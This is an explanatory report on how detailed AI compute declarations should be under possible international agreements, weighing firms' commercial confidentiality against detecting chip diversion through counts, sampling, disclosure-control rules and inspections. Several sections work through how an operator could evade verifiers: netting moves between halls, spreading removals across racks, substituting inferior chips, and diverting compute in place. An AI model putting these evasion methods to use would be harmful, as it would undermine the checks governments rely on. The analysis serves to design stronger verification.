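# How detailed should compute declarations be? Commercial confidentiality and the detection of diversion

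## Compute declarations, accounting units and diversion

In a compute declaration, a state or firm tells a verifier what AI computing hardware it holds, where that hardware is and, in some schemes, who uses it. The verifier, which may be an international agency, another state or a national authority, checks the declaration. The hardware consists mainly of AI chips, specialised processors that firms install by the thousand in data centres to train AI models and run them for users. "Compute" refers to both this hardware and the computing work it can do.

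The simplest declaration would be a table listing each site, its operator, the models of chip installed there, the number of each and the date of the count. A fuller version might add serial numbers, the position of each chip in the building, arrivals and departures since the last declaration, and the tenants who rent the machines. A list of every chip, user and hour would let a verifier check a great deal, but it would also reveal a great deal to competitors. A single total for a whole region would reveal very little, but an operator could then move capacity around inside the region without changing the total. This trade-off depends largely on the accounting unit, which is the smallest physical or organisational unit for which the declarer gives a separate figure.

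### Why an agreement might need declarations

States may one day want rules on the most powerful AI systems, such as a limit on the compute used to train one model, or tests that a model must pass before wide release. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that a state may refuse to restrain itself if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same. They say a verifier must confirm both that the uses of compute a state reports comply with the rules and that there are no unreported uses, in known or hidden data centres. A declaration of hardware helps mostly with detecting unreported use, because it shows the capacity of known sites and therefore how much activity their reports should account for.

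Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put locating chips first. A verifier would establish where the chips are at some starting date, through self-reports backed by inspection or by monitoring the plants that make them, and then keep track of them. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because the chip supply chain is narrow, covert sites may be hard to find, and distributed training (spreading one training run over several sites) increasingly lets separate data centres work as one.

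Declarations make inspections more useful, although a verifier could in principle build its inventory from factory records without them. If an operator has declared 14,400 chips in a hall and an inspector counts 14,000, the operator must explain the missing 400. Without the declaration, the inspector would know only how many chips were in the hall. An operator can refuse to explain or refuse entry. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define such refusal as a procedural violation, so that the verifier need not first prove what the operator was hiding.

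Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin at once if governments granted access, while most of the other mechanisms they survey need years of research. Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies they list.

### The position in December 2026

No international agreement appears to require compute declarations as of December 2026. The United States and China, whose participation would matter most, held talks on AI during the year, but their public accounts of the talks include no such requirement.

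During President Trump's visit to China in May, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed that they held the first session in September as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During President Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue, on AI's risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House gave similar accounts of this agreement. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy described the summit as ending without a formal AI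 agreement (*Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a November agenda of shared testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident mechanism was still not operational days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US public broadcaster VOA (2026) reported. Bessent said after the meeting that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included this point, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI). Udinmwen's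 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) added that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Another session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's UDN.

The talks dealt with warnings, ways of testing models, and military command. Hardware inventories, inspections and limits on training are absent from these accounts. American policy also makes an early change unlikely. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, as writing in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An international agency that collected declarations from states would be hard to reconcile with that position, but two governments could still exchange declarations directly.

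### From the chip to the cloud region

Anyone drafting a declaration has to choose which unit to count. Data centres are made up of nested units, each containing many of the next smaller one. These units have no standard sizes, so the figures in the table are orders of magnitude for large AI sites. The last column describes an invented campus, used as the worked example from here on.

| Unit | What it is | Rough number of AI chips | Invented campus |
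|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | One processor package | 1 | 100,800 chips |
| Rack | A cabinet of servers that share power and cooling | 8 to 72 | 1,400 racks of 72 chips |
| Data hall | A room or building full of racks | Thousands to tens of thousands | 7 halls of 200 racks (14,400 chips each) |
| Campus | Neighbouring buildings under one operator | Tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands | 1 campus |
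| Cloud region | Data centres that a cloud company sells as one location | Up to hundreds of thousands, on one or more campuses | Not specified |

Even the smallest accounting unit, the chip, needs a definition. Some recent AI chips join two pieces of silicon in one package, so the same rack holds 72 chips or 144 depending on how the parties define a chip. Larger units are even less precisely defined. A cloud region is a commercial label, and a company can change its boundaries without moving any machines. An agreement that used regions as its accounting unit would therefore have to fix their boundaries itself. Nuclear safeguards involve a similar choice about where to draw the boundaries of a material balance area, for which inspectors measure what enters, what leaves and what remains.

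Split ownership further complicates the ladder of accounting units. Under colocation, one firm runs the building and its power supply while tenants own or rent the hardware inside. The landlord can count the racks in each hall but may not know what they contain, and each tenant knows only its own chips. A campus total must therefore combine declarations from several parties, and the rules must specify who is responsible for it.

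In the invented example, the operator diverts 750 chips. Diversion means taking declared hardware, or its computing time, for a forbidden or undeclared purpose or user. The number is based on a threshold in a United States export rule and amounts to a little over ten racks, 5.2 per cent of one hall and 0.74 per cent of the campus. The size of the diversion has to be stated because a detection probability, the chance that a check of a given design reveals a diversion, means little without it.

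A diversion of 750 chips is small by the standards of this literature. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months, so this diversion alone would fall outside their scope. But Scher and Thiergart worry that holdings of perhaps 5,000 chips could be combined in a distributed training run, and seven campuses that each diverted 750 chips would supply 5,250. The significance of a 750-chip loss therefore depends on how many other sites could be losing the same amount at the same time.

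### Five dimensions of granularity

The granularity of a compute declaration, meaning how finely it divides what it reports, has five dimensions. Negotiators can set each one separately, so they don't have to choose a single level of detail between one number for the region and a list of every chip.

The time interval between declarations matters as much as the physical unit, which the ladder above describes. If the operator of the invented campus declares every rack, but only on 31 December, 750 chips can leave in February and return in November without affecting any declaration. A monthly total for the whole campus could expose that absence, even though it would give much less detail about where the chips are.

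Declarations can differ in how finely they distinguish types of hardware. "100,800 AI chips" gives little detail if the campus holds three generations of processor with very different speeds. The operator could list each model separately, or convert them all to a common measure such as total processing performance (TPP), which United States export controls use. A chip's TPP is roughly its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Adding up the TPP of all the chips gives an aggregate TPP for the site, which reflects computing power better than a chip count but does not reveal which models produced it.

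The numerical precision of a declaration depends on how its figures are rounded. The campus holds 100,800 chips before the diversion and, if the 750 leave the site, 100,050 after it. Both figures round to 100,000 at the nearest 5,000, so the declaration would remain true but would not show the loss.

Finally, a declaration can list every customer by name, identify customers only by code number or broad class ("domestic", "foreign", "government"), or omit them entirely. This choice need not depend on the physical unit. An operator could declare each rack's hardware without saying who rents it, or publish the names of its ten largest customers alongside a single hardware total for the region.

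One coarse and one fine setting for each dimension give 32 possible designs, so a firm's objection to one detail need not block the whole declaration. However, detail in one dimension can reveal what another withholds. If outsiders know that a single tenant occupies an entire hall, the total for that hall gives them the customer's total, even if the declaration doesn't name the customer.

### Three kinds of diversion

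What a verifier can detect depends on what happens to the hardware, and there are three cases: removal, substitution and in-place diversion.

In a removal, the operator takes 750 chips off the campus and continues to declare 100,800. A complete and accurate count finds 100,050. The inspections that Scher and Thiergart describe are mainly designed to detect this. Inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and install security cameras so that declared chips cannot leave unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart also discuss a remote method, in which a chip answers signals from servers around the world and the delay in its replies limits how far it can be from each server. This method would spare the operator a visit and might disclose only the chip's general location. However, the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

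In a substitution, the operator replaces 750 chips with inferior ones, so the count stays at 100,800. If the replacements have one fifth of the TPP of the originals, the campus loses computing power equal to 600 of its original chips, about 0.6 per cent of the total. To detect this, a verifier needs to know the hardware type as well as the number of chips, and needs a way to check the type, such as comparing serial numbers with the manufacturer's records or running a performance test on a sample. A label on the casing would not be enough if the operator is willing to move labels.

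With in-place diversion, the operator assigns 750 chips to a forbidden user or task for as long as it likes, without moving any of them. Data centres routinely reassign machines between users and tasks, and this is diversion only when the rules forbid the new use or require the operator to declare it.

A dispute from November 2026 shows how much depends on the rule. Chinese companies had been renting capacity in Southeast Asian data centres with advanced American chips to get computing power that US export restrictions kept them from buying directly. The United States tightened its curbs on this remote access, and Beijing called the move "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The dispute concerned one state's export controls and involved no declarations under an agreement, but a census of the chips would have produced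 the same count before and after the US change, because the chips stayed in the same buildings.

### Why a count cannot show in-place diversion

A count records how many chips are present at a given moment. In-place diversion changes how the computing time of those chips is used, which a count does not measure. The invented campus has 100,800 chips, which supply 100,800 × 720 = 72,576,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Those hours are divided between permitted work, forbidden work and idle time. The operator can increase the forbidden work by reducing either of the others, without changing the number of chips. A more detailed count would not reveal this, because the totals for the campus, halls and racks and the list of serial numbers would all still be correct.

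The operator could divert this much compute without setting aside 750 particular chips for an inspector to find. Running 750 chips for the whole month yields 540,000 chip-hours, and the operator could take the same amount by using every chip on the campus for about 10 minutes and 43 seconds a day. An inspector who examined any single chip would find it doing permitted work more than 99 per cent of the time. Such short slices might not suit every task, since a large training run would lose some of the time to stopping and restarting.

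Detecting this takes a record of activity. In what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", the data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done, the verifier tests whether the registry is accurate, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to allow a violation. In the example, even if the verifier could confirm 99 per cent of the month's chip-hours, 725,760 would be left over, more than the 540,000 the diversion needs. It would have to confirm over 99.25 per cent to leave too few. It would also have to confirm idle hours, since an operator could report forbidden work as idle time.

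Checking the registry is harder than keeping it. Scher and Thiergart review a proposal for the verifier to rerun part of the declared work and compare results, which requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the models and data involved. Another proposal is to infer the type of work from outside measurements such as power consumption, which they expect to be difficult against a state that is trying to deceive. They are more hopeful about limiting the data connections between groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' requests but cannot efficiently join a large training run. This would rule out one forbidden use without any record of the permitted ones, but it would not stop a forbidden customer whose work fits inside a single group. To detect that customer, the verifier needs to know who used the chips and when, which firms have commercial reasons to keep confidential.

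## What fine-grained declarations reveal

A list of hardware contains no AI models, training data or program code, the secrets that Baker and colleagues most want verification to protect. But someone who combines the list with product catalogues, news reports and announced contracts can infer how a firm has designed its systems, when it will open new capacity and who will use it. Firms guard such facts closely. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI developers on how much they publish and found them especially secretive about training compute, the amount of computation used to make a model. AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, published that figure in 2024 but had stopped by 2025.

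A firm loses no confidentiality by declaring a figure that outsiders already have. The loss is limited to what a diligent outsider could not have worked out without the declaration, so assessing it has to start with what that outsider could estimate.

### What outsiders can already estimate

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they must shed so much heat. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They think satellites might fail to detect smaller data centres.

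The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. At the end of November 2026, its database covered 99 data centres with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts (the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling). The largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by the AI developer SpaceXAI, at 1,246 megawatts and with performance equivalent to 1,475,000 H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covered about 45 per cent of the world's AI compute on 6 November, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 78 per cent.

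Ownership is easier to trace than location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, at an earlier stage of this work, the organisation had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company but had found the buildings for only 15 per cent of them.

Epoch AI estimates the size of a site by identifying the type of cooling equipment in satellite images and counting the units and their fans. It uses a statistical model to estimate cooling capacity from these observations, and IT power from cooling capacity. Its analysts then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the server, to get the number of chips. They often don't know the chip model, so they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. They check their estimates against building permits and company statements. For a Google building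 in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

The method can also produce large errors. When the analysts mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, they estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for its size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Overall, Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to lie within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

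In an autumn entry for Stargate Abilene, a Texas site used by the developer OpenAI, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) recorded an increase of 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips and 206 megawatts. The invented campus has the same number of chips, so if they were B300s, it would also need about 206 megawatts, or 2.04 kilowatts per chip. Without a declaration, an outsider who knew the chip model but whose power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction could only place the campus between 72,000 and 141,000 chips. Declaring the chip count would replace that range with an exact number, 100,800.

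Even a perfect analysis of a site can leave Epoch AI unsure who uses it, because cloud companies often keep their rental deals secret. This makes estimates of each developer's total compute imprecise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that Anthropic used 1.19 million H100-equivalents of compute in December 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 842,000 to 1,717,000. A declaration that named customers would therefore add much more to public knowledge than one that gave only the size of a large campus.

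### From racks and networks to system design

A competitor learns little from a declared rack on its own. If an operator declares racks of 72 Nvidia B200 chips, anyone can look up their speed and power use in a public data sheet. A competitor can learn more from the declarations of a company that designs its own chips, as Google and Amazon do, because the company need not publish how it arranges them in racks.

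The connections between racks are more revealing. When several thousand chips train one model, they must constantly exchange gradients, the corrections that each group of chips works out for the model. Answering a user's question takes far less traffic between groups. The connection limits that Scher and Thiergart favour, for groups of perhaps 128 chips, rely on this difference. A competitor can use the same difference to infer from a declaration what each hall is for. Halls divided into small, weakly connected groups probably serve customers, while a hall with fast links throughout can be used for training.

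The network also sets a ceiling on the size of a training run. Suppose the operator of the invented campus declares that fast links join all 14,400 chips in each hall but do not run between halls. By the Abilene figures, each B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, and an H100 performs at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. A competitor who assumes a 90-day run at 40 per cent of peak speed calculates:

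14,400 × 2.5 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

If fast links joined all seven halls, the result would be seven times as large, about 1.6 × 10²⁷. The chip count is the same in both cases, so the competitor needs the network entry to know which figure applies. Either figure is only a ceiling, because the operator might be using the chips for hundreds of small experiments. But it is still information about training compute, which developers have become less willing to publish. A verifier enforcing a limit on training runs would want the network entry for the same reason, so it is hard to leave out of the declaration.

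### From hall totals to deployment plans

Outsiders can follow construction building by building, even in China, where companies publish little. *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's analysts judged that Building 1 was running in June 2025, because the structure was complete and the moving fans had left coloured smears in a satellite image. They added Building 4 in May 2026 and Building 5 in August, by which time their estimate for the site had risen from 19,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

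They have to assume what happens inside the buildings. For Building 2, they allowed three months to install servers after the structure was finished, and so forecast an opening in late December 2026. For Building 6, expected in February 2028, they multiplied a reported capacity of 100,000 chips by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development area. Monthly declarations for each hall would replace both assumptions with declared figures.

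Suppose the invented campus is still filling up, and its operator declares 43,200 chips at the end of December, 57,600 in January, 72,000 in February and 86,400 in March. A competitor sees that the operator installs one hall of 14,400 chips a month and can expect the seventh hall to be full by the end of April. If the declaration also gives the chip model, the competitor learns when the newest generation arrived and can guess what share of the manufacturer's output the operator has secured. This information helps the competitor time a product launch or decide how much capacity to order.

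The monthly campus total alone shows how fast chips are being installed. Figures for each hall also show where they are being installed, and can reveal that a finished hall is empty, perhaps because chips are late or a customer has withdrawn. An operator that mainly wants to keep its construction schedule confidential would gain more from declaring less often than from merging its halls into one figure.

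### Subtracting one month from the next

Successive declarations can also identify a customer whom neither of them names. Here are the last two from the invented campus.

| | 31 March | 30 April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halls 1 to 6 | 86,400 chips | 86,400 chips | 0 |
| Hall 7 | 0 | 14,400 chips | +14,400 |
| Campus | 86,400 chips | 100,800 chips | +14,400 |

At 2.04 kilowatts each, the 14,400 new chips need about 29.4 megawatts. Suppose that on 20 April an AI developer announced a three-year, $1.1 billion contract for "about 30 megawatts" of this operator's capacity from 1 May, without saying where. The size and date match, so a competitor can be fairly confident that the developer is the new tenant of hall 7.

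The competitor can then work out the price. Over three years the hall supplies 14,400 × 26,280 = 378,432,000 chip-hours, and $1.1 billion divided by that is about $2.91 per chip-hour. The operator and its customer had published the deal's value but kept the unit price confidential. The estimate would be wrong if the contract also covered storage or staff, and the match would be doubtful if two developers had announced deals of about 30 megawatts that month.

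Declaring only the campus total would not have hidden the match with the contract, since that total rises by the same 14,400 chips. Declaring it quarterly might have. If the operator had also removed 3,600 old chips during the quarter, the campus total would have risen by 10,800, or about 22 megawatts, and would no longer match the contract. But quarterly figures for each hall would show the arrival and the removal separately, making the match easy again. The reporting interval and the physical unit therefore have to be chosen together. If inspectors' counts from repeated visits leaked, anyone who saw them could subtract one from the next to find the same changes.

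Public estimates already make something close to this possible. On 31 October 2026, Epoch AI raised its count of Google's TPU v7 chips at Anthropic's Lake Mariner site from 25,100 to 125,600, so a reader can work out that the customer gained about 100,500 chips there. In late November, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, and three days later at 1,246. These dates show when analysts updated an estimate, which may be well after the machines started. The named user can also be a guess. In a revision of 30 October, Epoch AI marked Meta as the "speculative" user of a site in Cedar Rapids and cut the site's projected compute by 39 per cent. Declarations would replace such guesses with exact counts tied to a known date, and that exactness makes the match with a contract convincing.

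### When a total still gives a tenant away

Adding several tenants' figures together often fails to keep each one confidential. Statistical agencies have the same difficulty when they publish, say, the total turnover of all mining companies in a region. If there is only one such company, the total is its turnover. If there are two, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's.

Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, collect the methods that agencies use against this. The chapter *Magnitude tabular data* recommends a test called the p% rule. Let X be the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the second largest. The total is sensitive if

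X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁.

The rule assumes that the most dangerous reader is the second-largest contributor, who knows x₂ and can subtract it from X. The result, X − x₂, is an upper limit for x₁ and exceeds it by the amount on the left of the formula. If that excess is less than p per cent of x₁, the estimate is too close to x₁.

Suppose three tenants share the invented campus, with 80,000, 15,000 and 5,800 chips. The left side is 100,800 − 80,000 − 15,000 = 5,800. At p = 10 the right side is 8,000, which is larger, so the campus total fails. How closely a reader can estimate the largest tenant's 80,000 chips depends on what they already know.

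| Who makes the estimate | Subtracts | Upper limit for the largest tenant | Excess over the true 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | 0 | 100,800 | 26% |
| The third tenant | 5,800 | 95,000 | 18.75% |
| The second tenant | 15,000 | 85,800 | 7.25% |
| The second and third tenants together | 20,800 | 80,000 | 0% |

Rounding this total does not protect the largest tenant. If the operator declares 100,000 chips, to the nearest 5,000, the second tenant can work out that the true total is at most 102,500 and that the largest tenant has at most 87,500. That estimate is 9.4 per cent too high, which is still within the 10 per cent margin. The same rounding concealed the removal of 750 chips, so it would also prevent the verifier from detecting the diversion.

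A long list of tenants does not guarantee confidentiality either. *Magnitude tabular data* describes a region with one big mining company and 50 tiny ones, where the big company has 99 per cent of the turnover, so the total is very close to that company's own figure. With a single tenant there is no protection, because X equals x₁ and the left side of the formula is zero whatever value p takes. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the compute at that Memphis site, which Epoch AI estimates at 276,000 H100-equivalents. An exact declaration for the site would therefore reveal exactly how much compute Anthropic rents there. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* names three users of the larger neighbouring site, and whether the total would protect the largest of them depends on shares that are not public.

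Extending the area helps only if it brings in more contributors of substantial size. A cloud region may combine several campuses and thousands of customers, which could protect each customer well, but a single company owns the region, so the total still reveals that company's capacity there exactly. A worldwide total would pass the test for owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. If the two largest owners are among those five, subtracting their shares leaves at least 29 per cent of the total, which is more than the required 10 per cent of the largest share, at most 7.1 per cent of the total.

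Withholding a sensitive figure works only if readers cannot reconstruct it. If the operator declared the campus total and six of the seven halls, anyone could find the missing figure by subtraction (100,800 − 86,400 = 14,400). Agencies therefore withhold a second, harmless figure as well, so that subtraction yields only the sum of the two. This would leave the verifier with one fewer hall to check.

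Agencies also keep the value of p secret, which would be hard to do in an agreement that governments have negotiated. If the second tenant knew that p was 10, it could infer from the release of a total that the total had passed the test, and could then divide its upper limit for the largest tenant by 1.1.

### Who learns the figure

The p% rule is meant for published tables, which every competitor can read. A compute declaration goes to a verifier, who may not share it further. In that case, the second tenant never sees the total and cannot subtract its own usage from it. The harm from disclosing a figure depends on who eventually gets it, whether through authorized access or a leak.

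Competitors would pay for much of this information, and some already do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model of data-centre activity that draws on satellite images, for uses such as forecasting and business intelligence. A competitor would want the installation schedule, the split between training and serving users, and the price per chip-hour, but would have little use for the position of a particular rack.

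An operator's customers would most want to know its spare capacity. If a declaration shows that a data hall is full of machines but has no tenant, a customer renewing its contract can hold out for a lower price. Another customer may discover that the operator gave the newest chips to a rival tenant. The operator bears these losses even when the agreement regulates only its tenants.

A rival state is harder to classify, because under an agreement between two governments it may be the intended reader. It needs the other side's hardware totals to judge compliance, so disclosing them is part of the agreement, but it does not need all the detail that comes with them. The United States can already follow the growth of Huawei's campus by satellite. A count of each chip model at every Chinese site would reveal more, because tracking the total for the newest model each month would show how many China's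 factories were producing. China, in turn, could learn from customer names which American sites do government work.

Finally, a saboteur could use a rack-level declaration to find where damage would do the most harm. The address of a large campus is already known, and its cooling plant and substation are visible from above. The declaration would also show which hall holds a government tenant and where to find the equipment that links thousands of chips. Removing customer names would do little to reduce this risk if the declaration still included the building's layout. A table of chip counts by hall, without positions or network details, would be much less useful to a saboteur.

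For small sites, even the address would be new information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that states could legally require owners to report every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the 10,000-chip level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The owner of a large campus would mostly be giving more precise figures for what outsiders already estimate, while the owner of a 100-chip cluster might be disclosing for the first time that it exists.

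## What coarse declarations can hide

How many chips an operator could remove undetected depends on the size of the accounting unit, the accuracy of the verifier's measurements and how the operator spreads the removals. The invented campus, with 1,400 racks in seven halls, is simple enough that we can work this out in full.

### Netting

Suppose the operator moves 750 chips from hall 3 to spare space in hall 5. Hall 3 drops from 14,400 chips to 13,650 and hall 5 rises to 15,150, but the campus total stays at 100,800 because the two changes cancel out. This is called netting. If the chips go to another campus in the same region, both campus totals change, but netting leaves the regional total the same.

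The move would be diversion if, for example, the agreement barred hall 5's tenant from using the newest chips. A verifier who received only the campus total would have no reason to ask about the move.

An operator can also net arrivals against departures. Suppose it takes delivery of 3,000 new chips in May and sends 750 old ones to an undeclared site. If it declares only the closing balance of 103,050, it appears to have received 2,250 chips and lost none. The verifier can find the gap if the manufacturer reports shipping 3,000 chips and the operator has declared no departures:

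100,800 + 3,000 − 0 − 103,050 = 750 chips unexplained.

Separate figures for each hall do not stop an operator from covering a shortage in one hall with chips from another if inspectors need several days to count the campus. After the inspectors finish hall 1, the operator could move 750 chips from it to fill a gap in hall 7 before they get there. Each hall would match its declaration when counted, even though the campus was 750 chips short. To prevent this, inspectors could count all the halls at once, seal or watch each hall after counting it, or record serial numbers and check for duplicates.

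### The smallest loss a measurement can reveal

Most measurements have some error, so a small gap between the declared and measured numbers is weak evidence of diversion. Let σ be the standard error of the verifier's estimate, in chips, and assume that the errors are normally distributed around zero.

If no chips are missing, the declared number exceeds the measured one by more than 1.645σ in 5 per cent of checks. A verifier who accepts 5 per cent false alarms therefore raises the alarm above that point. If L chips are missing, the gap is centred on L instead of zero, and the verifier misses the loss whenever the gap falls below 1.645σ. For this to happen only 5 per cent of the time, L has to lie a further 1.645σ above the alarm point:

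L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ, or about 3.3σ.

The table gives this limit for three sizes of error. The region is an invented one with five campuses like the example.

| Unit | Chips | Limit at 0.2% error | Limit at 1% error | Limit at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hall | 14,400 | 95 | 475 | 2,370 |
| Campus | 100,800 | 660 | 3,300 | 16,600 |
| Region | 504,000 | 3,300 | 16,600 | 82,900 |

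The 1 per cent column is an assumption for illustration. With a 1 per cent error, a verifier checking the regional total could not reliably detect the loss of an entire hall.

If the operator takes all 750 chips from one hall, a check of that hall will almost certainly reveal the loss, which is 5.2 times the hall's standard error of 144 chips. A check of the campus total will probably miss it, because 750 chips is only 0.74 times the campus's standard error of 1,008. The campus check would raise an alarm 18 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when nothing is missing.

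The operator can do better by taking about 107 chips from each of the seven halls. Each loss is then 0.74 times the hall's standard error, so each hall's check has the same 18 per cent chance of detecting the loss as the campus check. The chance of an alarm in at least one hall is higher, but testing seven halls also makes a false alarm more likely.

The table assumes that the percentage error is the same for a campus as for a hall. This is realistic if one fault affects every hall alike, such as a wrong figure for the power each chip uses, because seven errors of 144 chips then add up to 1,008. If the halls had unrelated errors, these would partly cancel, and the error of their sum would be only 144 × √7 ≈ 381 chips. The campus limit would fall to about 1,250, which is still too high to reveal 750 missing chips reliably. Repeated checks also help if their errors are unrelated. Averaging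 20 monthly measurements would then bring the table's campus limit just below 750, but averaging does not remove a constant fault.

### Sampling the racks

An inspector who opens a rack and counts its 72 chips should make almost no error. The uncertainty comes from the racks that stay closed. A missing rack would be easy to notice, so we assume that the operator leaves every rack in place and removes only what is inside.

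If chips are missing from D of N racks and the inspector opens n racks chosen at random, the chance of finding nothing wrong is

P(miss) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the hypergeometric formula, which applies when nobody checks the same rack twice. For 95 per cent detection, n must be large enough to bring P(miss) down to 5 per cent.

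The 750 chips would fill ten racks and part of an eleventh, so the first row of the table treats the loss as 11 whole racks.

| How the operator removes the chips | Racks affected | Share of all racks | Racks to open for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole racks | 11 | 0.8% | 333 |
| Ten chips from each of 75 racks | 75 | 5.4% | 54 |
| One chip from each of 750 racks | 750 | 53.6% | 4 |

The number of missing chips is nearly the same in each row, but a random rack is far more likely to be missing a chip when the operator spreads the loss. If one chip is missing from more than half the racks, an inspector has an even chance of finding a gap in the first rack. If 11 racks are empty, 99 out of 100 racks are in order, and the inspector has to open nearly a quarter of them. When the loss is spread, however, the inspector would have to count every chip in the four racks, because one missing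 chip among 72 would not be visible at a glance.

If the inspector draws serial numbers at random from a complete list of chips, checking 401 chips is enough for a 95 per cent chance of detection, however the operator spreads the loss. But those chips would sit in about 350 racks, so the inspector would do about as much walking as in the 333-rack check, and the operator would have to provide the list.

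An operator who expects both random sampling and hall measurements could plan for both. It would empty whole racks, which makes sampling harder, but only one or two in each hall, to stay below the detection limit of a hall measurement. Two racks hold 144 chips, exactly one standard error of that measurement, so a hall check would detect their loss only about 26 per cent of the time. The verifier should therefore plan to open 333 racks. If a hall check did raise an alarm and all 11 empty racks were in that hall, opening 47 of its 200 racks would be enough.

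Chips may also be missing because of repairs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 data-centre chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate the invented campus would replace about 450 chips a year, and if each replacement took a week, about nine chips would be absent at any time. One gap in one rack therefore does not prove diversion, but two incomplete racks among four would be very hard to explain by repairs.

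### Counts, labels and cameras

Several independent checks can test a declared number. They differ in the unit they cover, and each leaves something out.

| Level | Independent checks | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | Counting chips, reading serial numbers, testing whether the chips work | Changes between visits |
| Hall | Cameras at the doors, a power meter on the hall's computers | Substituted chips, changes in workload |
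| Campus | Cameras at the gates, a meter at the grid connection, satellite images | Moves between halls |
| Region | Shipping and customs records, tests of how fast chips respond | Moves between nearby buildings |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), the broadest survey of such checks, describes ten. A state could use five without its rival's consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Another three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two, location tracking and automatic reporting of forbidden uses, depend on features built into the chips.

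The list of ten methods was compiled from earlier research and informal interviews, without testing the methods, but it includes ways to evade each one. Most are for finding unauthorised data centres or training runs. Data-centre inspection is best suited to finding 750 missing chips, because inspectors can compare the identifiers on the chips with the declared inventory.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, though this rating is a judgement rather than a measured error rate. They propose that inspectors read the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and compare them with the operator's records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as ready to use now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

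An operator can also deceive inspectors who count correctly. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro illegally shipped servers to China and put non-working replicas in their place, with copied manufacturer labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors who only counted boxes and read labels would have found nothing missing. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works, and they suggest that inspectors could verify a powered-on chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it. That test takes longer for each chip, so it is better suited to a sample than to every chip.

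They also suggest asking the owner to send in chips, chosen at random by serial number, within 24 to 48 hours. For export controls, the owner would send them to a US embassy or a similar office, and the short deadline would help show that the chips were already in the country. This would not show which hall the chips came from. Timing how fast a chip responds to distant servers would not show this either, because an extra 300 metres of cable adds only about three millionths of a second to the round trip.

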